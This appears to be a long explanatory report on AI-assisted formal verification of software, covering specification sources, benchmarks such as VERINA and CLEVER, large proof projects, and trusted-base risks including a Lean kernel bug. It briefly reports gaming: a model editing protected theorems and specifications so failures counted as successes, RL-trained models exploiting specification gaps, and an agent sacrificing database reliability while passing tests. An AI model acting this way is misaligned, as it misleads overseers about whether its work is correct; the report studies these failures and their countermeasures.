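Suppose someone asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list of integers, and a model writes this:

```
largest nil      = 0
largest (h :: t) = max h (largest t)
```

The function is wrong for lists of negative numbers. For `[-3]`, it compares −3 with 0 and returns 0. Whether a proof attempt exposes the bug depends on the specification.

| Source of the specification | What it requires | Outcome |
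|---|---|---|
| A person, before the code | If the list isn't empty, the result is in the list and no element is larger | No proof exists |
| A model, from the request | No element is larger than the result | The proof succeeds |
| A model, from the code | No element is larger than the result, and the result is in the list or is 0 | The proof succeeds |

The specification derived from the request omits half of what the user wanted. The specification derived from the code accurately describes the function, so it includes the bug as intended behavior.

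If the same model writes both the code and the specification, one misunderstanding can easily end up in both. The model may still get a requirement right, and a person can also forget half of it.

### A person writes the specification first

If the specification is right, the loop catches any code that violates it, so the model can safely rewrite the code as well as the proof. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a case from a decoder for the compression format Zstandard. The decoder uses a table of states. Each state gives a symbol to output, a number of bits to read and a number to add to those bits, and the sum is the next state. The blogger wrote a Lean function that builds this table from the frequencies of the symbols, with a theorem about any table it returns:

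1. The table has the right number of states.
2. Each symbol has the right number of states for its frequency.
3. Whatever bits the decoder reads, the next state is a valid one.
4. For each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

Several models could prove the theorem in about 20 minutes. They had to change the function first, because its imperative style was hard to reason about in Lean, but the theorem also holds for the new version.

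The theorem doesn't fix which states belong to which symbol, so a function could build a different table that meets all four conditions but misreads real files. It also doesn't cover cases where the function returns no table, so a function that always fails would satisfy it. The blogger used three sample tables from the format's official description as ordinary tests, which should expose both mistakes.

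The specification can also come from an existing library. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translated production cryptographic code from Rust into Lean and took the specifications from Lean libraries of cryptographic mathematics. The AI provers only had to show that the code matches the specifications. Because the specifications did not come from the code, bugs in one are unlikely to appear in the other.

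When the specification is fixed in advance, however, something has to check that the agent hasn't changed it. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, gave agents Lean files with gaps to fill. One model, Kimi K2.5, often edited parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone, for example by adding an assumption to the theorem or rewriting the specification. Some of these edits turned failed attempts into reported successes, because the kernel accepts a valid proof of the altered theorem. The final setup therefore compares each file with the original.

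A model can also exploit a weak specification without editing it. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write Dafny programs and rewarded them when the verifier accepted the result. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the accepted programs exploited gaps in the specifications instead of solving the task. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model respond to the verifier's errors over several turns. On the remaining tasks, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

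### A model derives it from a request

When the user supplies only a request in ordinary language, the loop checks the model's code against the model's own reading of that request. This catches slips in the code, such as a forgotten case, unless the specification contains the same slip, but it can't catch a misreading that affects both. For example, if the request is to "remove duplicates" and the user wants all copies of any repeated element gone, the model may write code and a specification that both keep one copy, and the proof will still succeed.

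De Moura argues that trying to prove a specification sharpens it, because a wrong assumption produces an unprovable goal. This happens if the assumption conflicts with the code or with another requirement, but not if the same misreading runs consistently through all of them. Kleppmann expects the main difficulty to move from writing proofs to knowing whether the proved properties are the ones that matter. He still considers this progress, since writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand.

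### A model derives it from existing code

When a model derives a specification from code, a proof that the code meets it shows that the model described the code correctly. The proof will break if a later change alters the described behaviour, and people can test other versions against the description. But the proof does not show that the original behaviour was right.

Formalizing code can reveal bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building applications with Claude. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed fixes for bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order of events. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) call this good news because formalization forces a model to reason explicitly about what the code assumes, but they point out that such a run does not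 show that the code is correct.

To recognise a bug, the model must have had some basis for inferring what the code should do, perhaps comments or a general expectation, such as that two processes should not overwrite each other's data. It would probably have more trouble spotting a wrong tax rate.

### How benchmarks divide the work

Clover (2023) was an early attempt to check a program's code, formal annotations and English description against one another. It works on small Dafny programs. Dafny checks the code against the annotations. A language model also regenerates each part from another, for example the annotations from the English, and Clover tests whether the new version matches the old one. It accepts a program only if every check succeeds. This "closed loop" includes the English description, which a theorem prover cannot read, but the checks that involve English depend on a model's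 judgement.

Later benchmarks score each part separately. *VERINA* (2025) uses Lean and defines three basic tasks and three combinations:

| Task | The model receives | The model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | description | code |
| Specification generation | description | specification |
| Proof generation | code and specification | proof |
| Specification-guided code generation | description and specification | code and proof |
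| Specification inference from code | description and code | specification and proof |
| End-to-end generation | description | all three |

The combinations correspond closely to the three ways of working above, except that *VERINA* always includes a description, which old code may lack.

Code is fairly easy to score by running tests, and proofs by running Lean. To score a specification, VERINA compares it with a reference written in advance. A generated specification is sound if it allows only results that the reference allows, and complete if it allows all of them. For `largest`, "no element is larger than the result" is complete but not sound, because it allows 0 for `[-3]`. According to Sosso and colleagues, VERINA first tries to settle the comparison with a prover that uses a language model. This rarely works, so most scores come from tests.

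*CLEVER* (2025) is stricter. It has 161 Lean problems, which its creators adapted from a well-known set of short Python exercises. The model has to complete four steps:

1. Write a specification from the description.
2. Prove that it is equivalent to a reference specification, which the model could not see in step 1.
3. Write the program.
4. Prove that the program satisfies the reference.

*VERINA* objects that this method assumes a sound and complete reference, which real projects don't have.

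Most other benchmarks for verified code avoid the problem by supplying the specification, so they measure how well a model can meet it. The vericoding benchmark and AlgoVeri, the set of 77 textbook algorithms, both do this in Dafny, Verus and Lean. A few newer benchmarks ask the model for specifications, including VeriBench, where it formalizes Python programs in Lean.

The scores from 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, because agents have since done much better. On CLEVER, the best 2025 systems completed all four steps for one problem out of 161, with a limit of ten minutes. Sosso and colleagues tested agents' proof generation on the 183 VERINA tasks they considered correct. Claude Code proved 136 of them (74%), and Numina-Lean-Agent, which adds search and planning tools to Claude Code, proved 159 (87%). Both used Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have overtaken.

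### Coding agents on CLEVER

Sosso and colleagues published their main study of CLEVER in May 2026 and later revised it. They ran three coding agents on all four steps: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with Kimi K2.5. The agents could run Lean and search Mathlib. Claude Code and Codex had one hour for each task, and OpenHands had four. The table combines results from several prompts, and Claude Code had one more prompt than each of the others.

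| Result | Claude | GPT-5.4 | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguably valid specifications (of 161) | 98.8% | 93.2% | 87.0% |
| Specifications proved equivalent to the reference (of 161) | 41.6% | 37.3% | 28.6% |
| Programs proved correct against sound references (of 78) | 89.7% | 92.3% | 67.9% |
| End to end, with the agent's own valid specification (of 157) | 96.2% | 90.4% | 75.2% |
| End to end by CLEVER's own rule (of 161) | 36.6% | 34.8% | 21.7% |

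The large gap between the two end-to-end scores comes mostly from errors in the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications to be wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all 80 findings. A common mistake was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For `largest`, this would give "the list isn't empty, and the result is in it", which no function can satisfy when the list is empty. Four problems, including one of those 80, had faults elsewhere in the files, in parts the agents couldn't change. Two of the four depended on famous open conjectures.

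Another 13 problems had a sound reference that none of Claude's specifications matched, because the description allowed more than one reading. The difference was usually in which inputs the specification covered. For example, one specification of `largest` might ignore the empty list, while another might require the function to return 0 for it. Both are reasonable, but they are not equivalent, because a function that returns 7 for the empty list satisfies only the first. When Claude had to list every reasonable reading of 105 problems, it wrote 290 specifications, and only 15 matched the reference.

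Equivalence can also be too easy to prove. CLEVER states it roughly as

∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ⟺ (∀x. Q(f, x)),

where *P* and *Q* are the two specifications, *f* is any program and *x* any input. If no program can satisfy either specification, both sides are false for every *f* and the equivalence holds, even if *P* and *Q* are about completely different things. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

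The figures of 98.8% and 96.2% depend partly on Claude's judgement of its own work. A specification counted as valid if Claude compared it with the reference and considered it a reasonable reading of the description. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's arguments and found them reliable, but CLEVER's creators reviewed only the verdicts on the benchmark. The 92.3% figure is firmer evidence because it counts proofs that Lean accepted against references that had passed the audit.

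The flawed references are also a natural test of what happens when a person writes the specification first and gets it wrong. While trying to prove programs correct, Claude noticed the flaw in 44 of the 81 entries with a flawed reference or helper definition. For 34 of the others, it wrote a program and proved that it satisfied the faulty specification. This happened most often when the flaw made the specification weaker (13 of 17 such entries, compared with 21 of the other 64). Proof attempts therefore tend to miss specifications that are too weak, though a failed proof often reveals one that is impossible to satisfy.

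Sosso and colleagues conclude that CLEVER is no longer the challenge for modern agents that its designers intended. They recommend moving from single functions to programs with many functions or whole repositories.

### A processor interpreter written in Rocq

Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, tried this with a program that imitates a processor by carrying out 47 basic instructions from RISC-V, an open design for processor instructions. A theorem prover's own language is poorly suited to input and output, so their system writes only the logic as Rocq functions. It proves properties of these functions, then translates them into C++ and connects them to a small amount of ordinary C++ code.

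Using Claude Opus 4.7, the system finished in 30 minutes and used about 21 million tokens.

| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Rocq types and functions | 937 |
| Rocq properties and proofs | 922 |
| C++ translated from Rocq | 2,848 |
| Other C++ code, without proofs | 88 |

The proofs cover both what an instruction should do and what it should leave unchanged. The instruction JALR, for example, adds an offset to the number in one register, clears the last bit of the result and jumps to that address. It also stores a return address in a second register. The system planned properties for the new address, the cleared bit and the return address, and another stating that memory and all other registers stay the same. If the program stored the return address before reading the register for the jump, it would fail when an instruction used the same register for both, and the proof attempt would expose the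 error.

Humans only chose the target and supplied the requirements, which came from the RISC-V manual. Nobody reviewed or edited the code, the proofs or the specifications during the run. Fang and Xiong correctly say that a hallucinated program cannot pass verification while violating its specification, but the model that wrote the program also wrote the specification, which could itself be wrong.

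In the JALR example, the property for the new address uses the same helper functions as the code. One of them, `sext_from`, turns a 12-bit offset into a full-size number that may be negative. If `sext_from` were wrong, the code and the property would be wrong in the same way, and the proof would still succeed. Only a separate property of `sext_from` could expose the mistake.

The finished interpreter passed all 265 tests and ran on 98.2 million automatically varied inputs without crashing or hanging. But the model wrote those tests as well, and a program can give wrong answers without crashing. Passing independently written tests would be better evidence that the model understood the manual. The result also relies on the translation from Rocq to C++, which Fang and Xiong assume to be correct.

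Fang and Xiong repeated the task with Dafny, where the system wrote 2,070 lines in 30 minutes but did not complete the verification. The solver kept timing out without indicating the cause, so the agent tried one variation after another. They conclude that Rocq suits agents better, but one run with each tool is weak evidence. Dafny also had the highest scores when Zhao and colleagues compared it with Verus and Lean on small algorithms.

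Automated verifiers can handle large projects. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), agents wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language with its own verifier. Vaughan (2026), in a commentary with the same title, puts the result at 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 proof obligations. A person supervised the agents but wrote no code. The proofs still missed several critical defects.

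### De Moura's case for proofs as a way to go faster

De Moura argues that verification, which most people think slows development down, could speed up work with AI. The user and the model first write a simple program that is slow but obviously correct, which serves as the specification. The model then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same result. Agents can then keep trying to make the program faster, and nobody has to review each change for errors as long as the proof still passes. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, reports that de Moura describes proofs as guardrails that let AI attempt optimizations engineers might avoid as too risky.

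His main example is lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, which AI agents wrote and proved. Its central theorem is that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, for any data under a gigabyte and any compression level. Agents then optimized the code repeatedly while preserving the theorem. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version in Rust. Other libraries were faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

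FizzBuzz is a counting game in which "Fizz" replaces multiples of 3 and "Buzz" multiples of 5, and programmers compete to print its output as fast as possible. In *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, Gopinathan (2026) describes how agents wrote a FizzBuzz program in 1,053 lines of assembly code over a few weeks, with a Lean theorem that it prints exactly the right bytes. The program printed at least 334 GB per second in every run. The human record was 224 GB per second on an older processor, but Gopinathan reports that the new program also beat the human one on the same machine.

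The argument assumes that the specification includes everything the user cares about. The lean-zip theorem would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, which would be faster than any real compressor. Benchmarks that measure file size would catch that, but an optimizer may sacrifice something less obvious. Lorica describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing data reliably, and the result passed its tests. De Moura himself gives the example of encryption code whose running time reveals parts of the key. A proof rules this out only if the specification requires constant running time.

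The theorem must also apply to the program that runs. Testing lean-zip with random inputs revealed two bugs (jmason.ie, 2026). One let an attacker disable the program, and no specification ruled this out. The other was in the Lean runtime, which the proofs assume is correct. Gopinathan avoids the runtime by proving the theorem about the assembly code, but that proof relies on an accurate model of the processor and of Linux.

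Finally, the extra speed has to justify the effort of proving each new version. In July 2026, ImperialViolet reported an attempt to prove that assembly routines matched Lean functions. It worked for tiny functions, but neither the blogger nor several models could make it work for larger ones. Gopinathan's agents managed a much larger program by December. The effort required may therefore be falling quickly, although few useful programs have a specification as short as the rules of FizzBuzz.

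## What large verification projects have proved

Agents wrote lean-zip and the FizzBuzz program with a proof in mind. Most of the software that people depend on is older, written in languages such as C by programmers who did not plan to verify it and left no formal specification. In 2026, several groups used AI to prove theorems about existing software. The theorems vary widely in content and in how closely they describe the program that runs.

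### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

The largest of these projects comes from Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from fuzz tests instead of being written for these libraries.

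Fuzzing means running a program on a very large number of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source software. It relies on short test programs called fuzz harnesses, each of which takes an arbitrary string of bytes and feeds it to a library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, give a made-up example. Their library lets a program read data in pieces, much as one reads a file, and the harness looks like this in outline:

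```
fuzz_test(input):
    h = open(input)
    if h is valid:
        read up to 64 bytes from h
        close h
```

A fuzzer runs the harness on as many inputs as time allows. The theorem covers every input up to a size limit:

```
for every input under 64 MB,
    every run of fuzz_test(input) ends normally
```

As Lim and colleagues describe it, the route from harness to checked proof has four steps:

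1. A compiler turns the library and the harness into one executable file for RISC-V processors. It also inserts extra checks known as sanitizers.
2. A program combines this file with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem. Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq.
4. Rocq's kernel checks the proof.

The sanitizers make "ends normally" a much stronger claim. When a C program reads past the end of a buffer, it often carries on with the wrong data instead of crashing. Sanitizers stop the program at that point, so a proof that it never crashes also rules out such memory errors. Some harnesses test more, for example by compressing the input, decompressing it and stopping if the result differs from the original. A proof about one of those harnesses covers that property too.

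### Why the theorem is about compiled code

The project stated its theorems about RISC-V machine code rather than the C source. A proof about the source would have to rely on the compiler being correct, and a compiler bug can make a correct source program misbehave. Once everything is in one executable file, its behaviour in the proof depends only on the machine code and on the models of the processor and operating system. RISC-V is also easier to model than the x86 processors in most PCs because its instruction set is much simpler.

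The price is very long proofs. The project covered 239 harnesses, or entry points, in a few weeks, and Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the total in the title. (Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions a billion lines. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and 239 of those would come to 143 million, so the lower figure looks more plausible for the finished proofs.)

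One entry point of cJSON, a small library that reads the data format JSON, has 391 lines of C and a proof of about 630,000 lines. That is about 1,600 lines of proof per line of C, compared with 23 for seL4, although the seL4 proof establishes much more than the absence of crashes. The ratio is lower per machine instruction. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives 600,000 lines of proof for an executable with 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

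Longer proofs cost more money because a model has to generate every line. Lim and colleagues say that using fewer tokens per proof, and reusing proofs when several programs depend on the same code, would help make verification as routine as fuzzing. Every executable in the project contains its own copy of the C library routines it calls, so without reuse an agent may have to prove similar facts about the same routine many times. Reuse is probably harder here than in an ordinary Rocq project, because the routine is at a different address in each executable.

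### How a failed proof leads to a patch

The example from Lim and colleagues contains a bug that shows how a proof attempt can expose an error. The library's `read` function copies `len` bytes starting at position `pos` of a buffer that holds `cap` bytes. The copy is safe if

```
pos + len ≤ cap
```

The function limits `len` to `cap` before copying, but it should limit it to `cap − pos`, the number of bytes that remain. The first read is unaffected because `pos` is 0. But if a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte buffer and then asks for 40 more, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end of the buffer. The proof would need 40 + 40 ≤ 64, which is false. An agent stuck on this goal can work out from it which calls would break the program.

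When Claude found a real bug during the project, it patched the library. The pipeline then generated a new theorem from the patched executable, which Claude proved. A patch could make the theorem easier to prove without fixing the bug, because a program that exits immediately never crashes. The project therefore penalized patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch.

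The search found hundreds of bugs. OpenNET cites a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. The overflow is now listed in the public register of security flaws. Some bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to reach. OSS-Fuzz had already tested these libraries, so this is strong evidence that attempting a proof finds bugs that fuzzing misses.

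For a library that needed a patch, however, the theorem describes the patched version, so anyone who still has the old version gets no guarantee from it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets whose code needed no changes, along with specifications for further targets that Claude could not prove.

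### What the proofs guarantee

For each of the 239 entry points, the theorem says that the test program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, under these conditions:

- The input is smaller than 64 MB.
- The program runs in a single thread.
- The program is one static RISC-V file, which loads no other code when it starts.
- It has a fixed memory budget.
- The processor and Linux behave as the formal models describe.

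The size limit is the easiest condition to relax, because the theorem can be regenerated with a higher limit and proved again. The choice of executable matters more. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load a different C library, glibc, at run time. Strictly, the theorems describe programs that hardly anyone uses. They are still good evidence about the libraries, because most memory errors in C code would show up on any processor, but that inference isn't part of the proof.

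The theorem also covers only what the harness does. In the example, the harness reads once, so the theorem is true even though any program that reads twice can trigger the bug. Lim and colleagues conclude that such a proof covers one way of using a library, not the whole library. They invented the example, so it isn't evidence of how often proofs miss bugs this way in the 123 libraries. But many libraries have functions that programs call repeatedly and in varying orders, so such gaps are unlikely to be rare.

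### A Python interpreter written and verified by Claude

Humans wrote the libraries. In the same project, Claude also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, using Rust, and verified it with Verus. The Rocq proofs are checked by a small kernel, but Verus does not have one, so this result lacks that check.

The project then tested how well the proofs catch errors by planting seven bugs in the interpreter. Random testing missed five of them, while the proofs missed none. Seven bugs are too few to estimate a rate, and testing might have done better on a different set. The result also depends as much on the specification as on the proofs. If the specification had covered only crashes, the proofs would probably have missed a bug that made the interpreter print a wrong sum.

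Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the zlib compression format. This theorem is more demanding than most of those from fuzz tests.

### Proofs about other compiled programs

A week after Anthropic's announcement, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof that deals with one of the gaps. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a Lean theorem about a 64-bit x86 program that includes glibc. The theorem covers the Linux process from start to exit.

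The function `strcmp`, which compares two strings, shows why this is harder than for RISC-V. In musl, the small C library that Anthropic's project used, the RISC-V version has 14 instructions with 4 branches. On the processor that Zellic chose, glibc selects a highly optimized version with 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The proof has to cover this version because glibc calls `strcmp` while starting up, before the program's own code begins.

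The theorem guarantees that every run that reaches `main`, where the program's own code begins, ends in a specified way. It allows the process to crash or get stuck during startup, but limits what the process may do in the meantime, such as what it may print. It also assumes a particular processor model, a kernel that never refuses the program's requests for memory, and no outside interference. The theorem covers real machine code of a kind that people run, but it applies to far fewer programs than Anthropic's project and has some narrow assumptions of its own. Like Anthropic's theorems, it applies only to single-threaded programs that load no other code.

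*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a Rocq proof about the compiled RISC-V code of xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The theorem covers eight processor cores that share memory, along with devices and interrupts. Claude Code wrote much of the proof, but the researchers planned it in detail, and their prompts totaled about three times the length of the paper. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the system, and one in the formal model of RISC-V, which such proofs assume is correct.

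*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, presents proofs about `libsignal`, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the Signal messenger. One of the proven properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages. The theorems apply to the library's unmodified machine code for 64-bit ARM processors, the type in most phones.

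People worked with an agent to write the specifications in Lean, which fuzz testing could not have supplied. A separate team of agents then produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. Readers still have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and the model of the processor. This is 0.4% of the size of the proof, but still a lot of dense material to review.

### Proofs about translated Rust

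Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero's pipeline for cryptographic Rust translates source code into Lean, and its theorems are about the translation. They applied it to eight pieces of code from two systems that let one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly.

One of these functions decides how far to shrink some data in one round of a protocol. It returns the smallest of three numbers: a fixed maximum, the distance to the final size and, if more input is due to join later, the distance to the size at which it joins. If the current size is 10, the final size 4, the next input joins at 8 and the maximum is 3, the answer is the smallest of 3, 6 and 2, which is 2. (The sizes are logarithms, so each step halves the data.)

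Aleph, an AI prover, proved two theorems about it in February 2026. The first is that the result never exceeds the maximum. The second is that, when no further input is due, the result also never exceeds the distance to the final size. The English summary omits that condition, so someone who read only the summary would think Lean had checked the general claim. That claim is also true, and probably not much harder to prove.

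Those two theorems are the only ones Klaus and colleagues credit to Aleph in detail. People still had to find loop invariants and prove some algebraic identities, though newer models can probably do more of this work.

Whether the theorems hold for the running program depends on the translator and the Rust compiler. The pipeline uses two translators, and an independent analysis found that one of them, Hax, mistranslates some Rust code. Klaus and colleagues kept to simple functions that Hax handles reliably. When a translator could not handle a function, they sometimes simplified it, so the theorem applies directly to the simplified version and not to the production code.

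### A model first, then the C++ code

Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, began with a model and added the code later. Monad accepts transactions before it has run the previous few blocks, so it has to use a balance that is three blocks old to judge whether someone can pay a fee. If the money is gone by the time the transaction runs, the whole chain can stop. Monad therefore reserves up to 10 units of its currency in each account for fees.

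The main theorem is that every accepted transaction can pay its fee when it runs. In July 2025, Category Labs proved it by hand in Rocq for a model of the design, which took four person-weeks. They had not written the code yet, and the proof exposed an error in the design document. The document's rule protected only the sending account's reserve, but some transactions can also take money out of a second account. That account might then be unable to pay for a transaction the network had already accepted.

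The proof of the model did not prevent a bug in the C++ code. While one group of developers was writing the reserve check, another changed what reading an account's balance meant, and the check did not reflect the change. The bug crashed one computer on a test network. Category Labs caught it long before the public launch and later proved that the C++ function matches the model.

The guarantee now covers the source code for half of the mechanism. The other half, which decides whether to accept a transaction, is written in Rust, and Category Labs has not verified it yet. The proof also assumes seven properties of the system that executes the transactions.

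### A Lean copy of CPython

Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, went furthest with models. CPython is the program that runs almost all Python code. Agents using Claude Opus 5.5 handled each of its functions in four steps:

1. An agent rewrites the function in Lean, following the original line by line.
2. The agent runs the copy and the real function on at least 50,000 difficult inputs and corrects any disagreement.
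3. It states a property that should always hold and proves it, or proves that it is false.
4. A second agent compares the work with the original and tries to find fault with it.

By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed the final review, which is 16% of CPython. The Lean code runs to 613,318 lines.

The review turned out to be essential. In the first attempt, the agents proved something about every function, but fewer than half of the functions that a reviewer checked had useful theorems. One theorem about the function that counts the numbers in a range stated that if it returns a number, that number is at least zero. This is true, but it would also be true of a function that always crashes. The reviewer now asks of every theorem whether a broken version of the function could satisfy it:

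| Version of the function | "If it returns, the result is at least 0" | "It always returns the right count" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | true | true |
| Always crashes | true | false |
| Returns 0 for very large numbers | true | false |
| Off by one when counting down | true | false |

Meeting this standard took several rounds of review. In the file that implements Python's types, reviewers accepted none of the 142 functions in the first round and 135 in the fifth. The number of accepted functions sometimes fell, because the project withdraws an accepted theorem, and everything that relies on it, if a reviewer finds that the theorem doesn't match how Python actually behaves.

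Such errors are possible because all the theorems are about the Lean copy. Only tests connect the copy to CPython, and they can miss differences. For example, in the copy of a function that writes JSON, requests for memory always succeed, so one theorem had a valid proof but was wrong about the real function. Andrews and Zhang therefore also run every accepted statement against real Python, which has caught several errors like this one.

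The project has produced 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are minor, but about 55 let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

### Finding bugs and establishing a guarantee

A proof project can be very good at finding bugs even if it guarantees little. A bug report needs only one input that makes the real program misbehave. Anyone can check it by running the program, whether or not the proof was finished or the model was accurate in other respects. The bugs in CPython are therefore real, although no theorem is about CPython itself and 84% of it has yet to pass review.

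Finding a bug may not require a proof. Category Labs repeatedly asked Claude Opus 4.8 to review the faulty C++ reserve check along with the design document, and it never found the bug. When they gave it a formal specification of the function and asked for a proof sketch, it produced a wrong one. They then asked it to look for a case that violated the specification, and it found the bug. Category Labs adds that agents sometimes spend days trying to prove a false statement, but find a counterexample at once when asked for one. For anyone who mainly wants to find bugs, writing the specification and asking for counterexamples is probably the best place to start.

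A guarantee is harder to get because it needs a finished proof, a theorem that covers what users care about, and a reliable connection between the theorem and the program they run. Keles, who is optimistic about formal verification, warns that people mean many different things when they call software "formally verified". Chaudhuri and colleagues' theorems come closest to meeting all three requirements, but they need a long specification. Anthropic's theorems are about real machine code but specify less of what the libraries should do.

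Better models may reduce the advantage of proof over review in finding bugs. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed another Monad design and missed a flaw that it found when it attempted a proof. By June, Opus 4.8 could find the flaw by review alone, though Category Labs can't rule out that earlier discussions of it had reached the training data. But a review that finds no bugs is still weak evidence that none exist. When Opus 4.8 reviewed the C++ reserve check, the only bug it reported in the code was not real, and it missed the one that had crashed the test network.

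## What must be trusted besides the proof

Nobody has to read the 6.5 million lines of proof about `libsignal`, because a kernel checks them. But anyone who relies on the result still depends on the kernel, on whatever the proof assumes, and on a model of the ARM processor that matches the chip in their phone. With the specification, these make up the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a checked proof to say something true about the running program. Apart from the specification, it has five layers:

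| Layer | What can go wrong | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | It accepts an invalid proof | A second kernel, written independently |
| Axioms and skipped proofs | The theorem depends on something nobody proved | A list of everything the theorem assumes |
| Translation into the prover's language | The theorem is about a different program | Running both versions on the same inputs |
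| Compiler and runtime | The compiled program misbehaves although its source is correct | Fuzzing, or a proof about the machine code |
| Machine model | The real processor or operating system behaves differently | Official conformance tests |

Few projects depend on all five. A proof about machine code, for example, does not require trust in a compiler, but it relies heavily on the machine model.

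### A bug in Lean's kernel

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, although it was invalid. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement that is false by definition. Every statement follows from `False`, so a kernel that accepts a proof of `False` can be made to accept a proof of any statement.

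de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the bug to nested data types, such as a tree in which every node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel rewrites these definitions into a simpler form. In some cases the rewriting dropped an argument before the kernel had checked its type. The mistake was in the program and not in Lean's logic, and the developers posted a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

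A proof written in good faith would be unlikely to trigger this bug. The part of Lean that reads a user's file also checks the argument, so an attack had to bypass it and send the definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested forbidding programs that do this. De Moura calls the idea misguided, because an attacker could also tamper with Lean's compiled files or its memory. The kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

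Nanoda, an independent Lean checker written in Rust, also accepted Kumar's proof. It did check the spot that the official kernel had missed, but the version in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which the proof also exploited. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took the episode as evidence against independent checkers. Paulson created Isabelle, which does not need to store proof terms for a second program to check. He knew of no case of an independent checker catching a soundness error that a prover's own kernel had missed, and he compared proof terms to a spare car that you tow everywhere but that fails when you need it.

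De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, gives some evidence on the other side. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more bugs in the Lean kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This shows that the two kernels tend to have different bugs, so an attacker who has to find one in each has a much harder job. It doesn't show how often a second checker would help an ordinary project, because Selsam was deliberately looking for bugs.

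AI has made such bugs easier to find. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found another one that July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. In an experiment by Tristan Stérin, AI agents looked for contradictions in provers and found soundness bugs in both Rocq and Lean, which were reported to the developers. The Rocq result matters because Anthropic's proofs about 123 libraries, and many other software proofs so far, rely on Rocq's kernel.

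### More kernels, some with proofs of their own

A second kernel helps only if it was not copied from the first. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a Lean checker written in Lean, with proofs that parts of it are correct. The checker follows the official kernel closely, so it had the same bug with nested types. The proofs did not yet cover nested types, and de Moura expects that trying to finish them would have exposed the bug.

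By October, Lean came with four extra kernels, and the command `lake check --paranoid` runs them all. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) singles out con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. "Consistent" means that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of `False` unless set theory is itself contradictory. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

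The official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, which is slightly circular. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. To reduce that dependence, the developers translated con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug could make both accept an invalid proof only if it affected Lean and Rust in the same way.

The remaining difficulty is size. De Moura says the current method of running external kernels does not scale to the largest libraries, and some people are already proposing libraries of more than a billion lines.

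### What the SP1 proofs assume

An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. If an axiom is false, theorems that depend on it may be false too. Provers also let authors postpone a proof by writing `sorry` in Lean or `Admitted` in Rocq, and the file still compiles.

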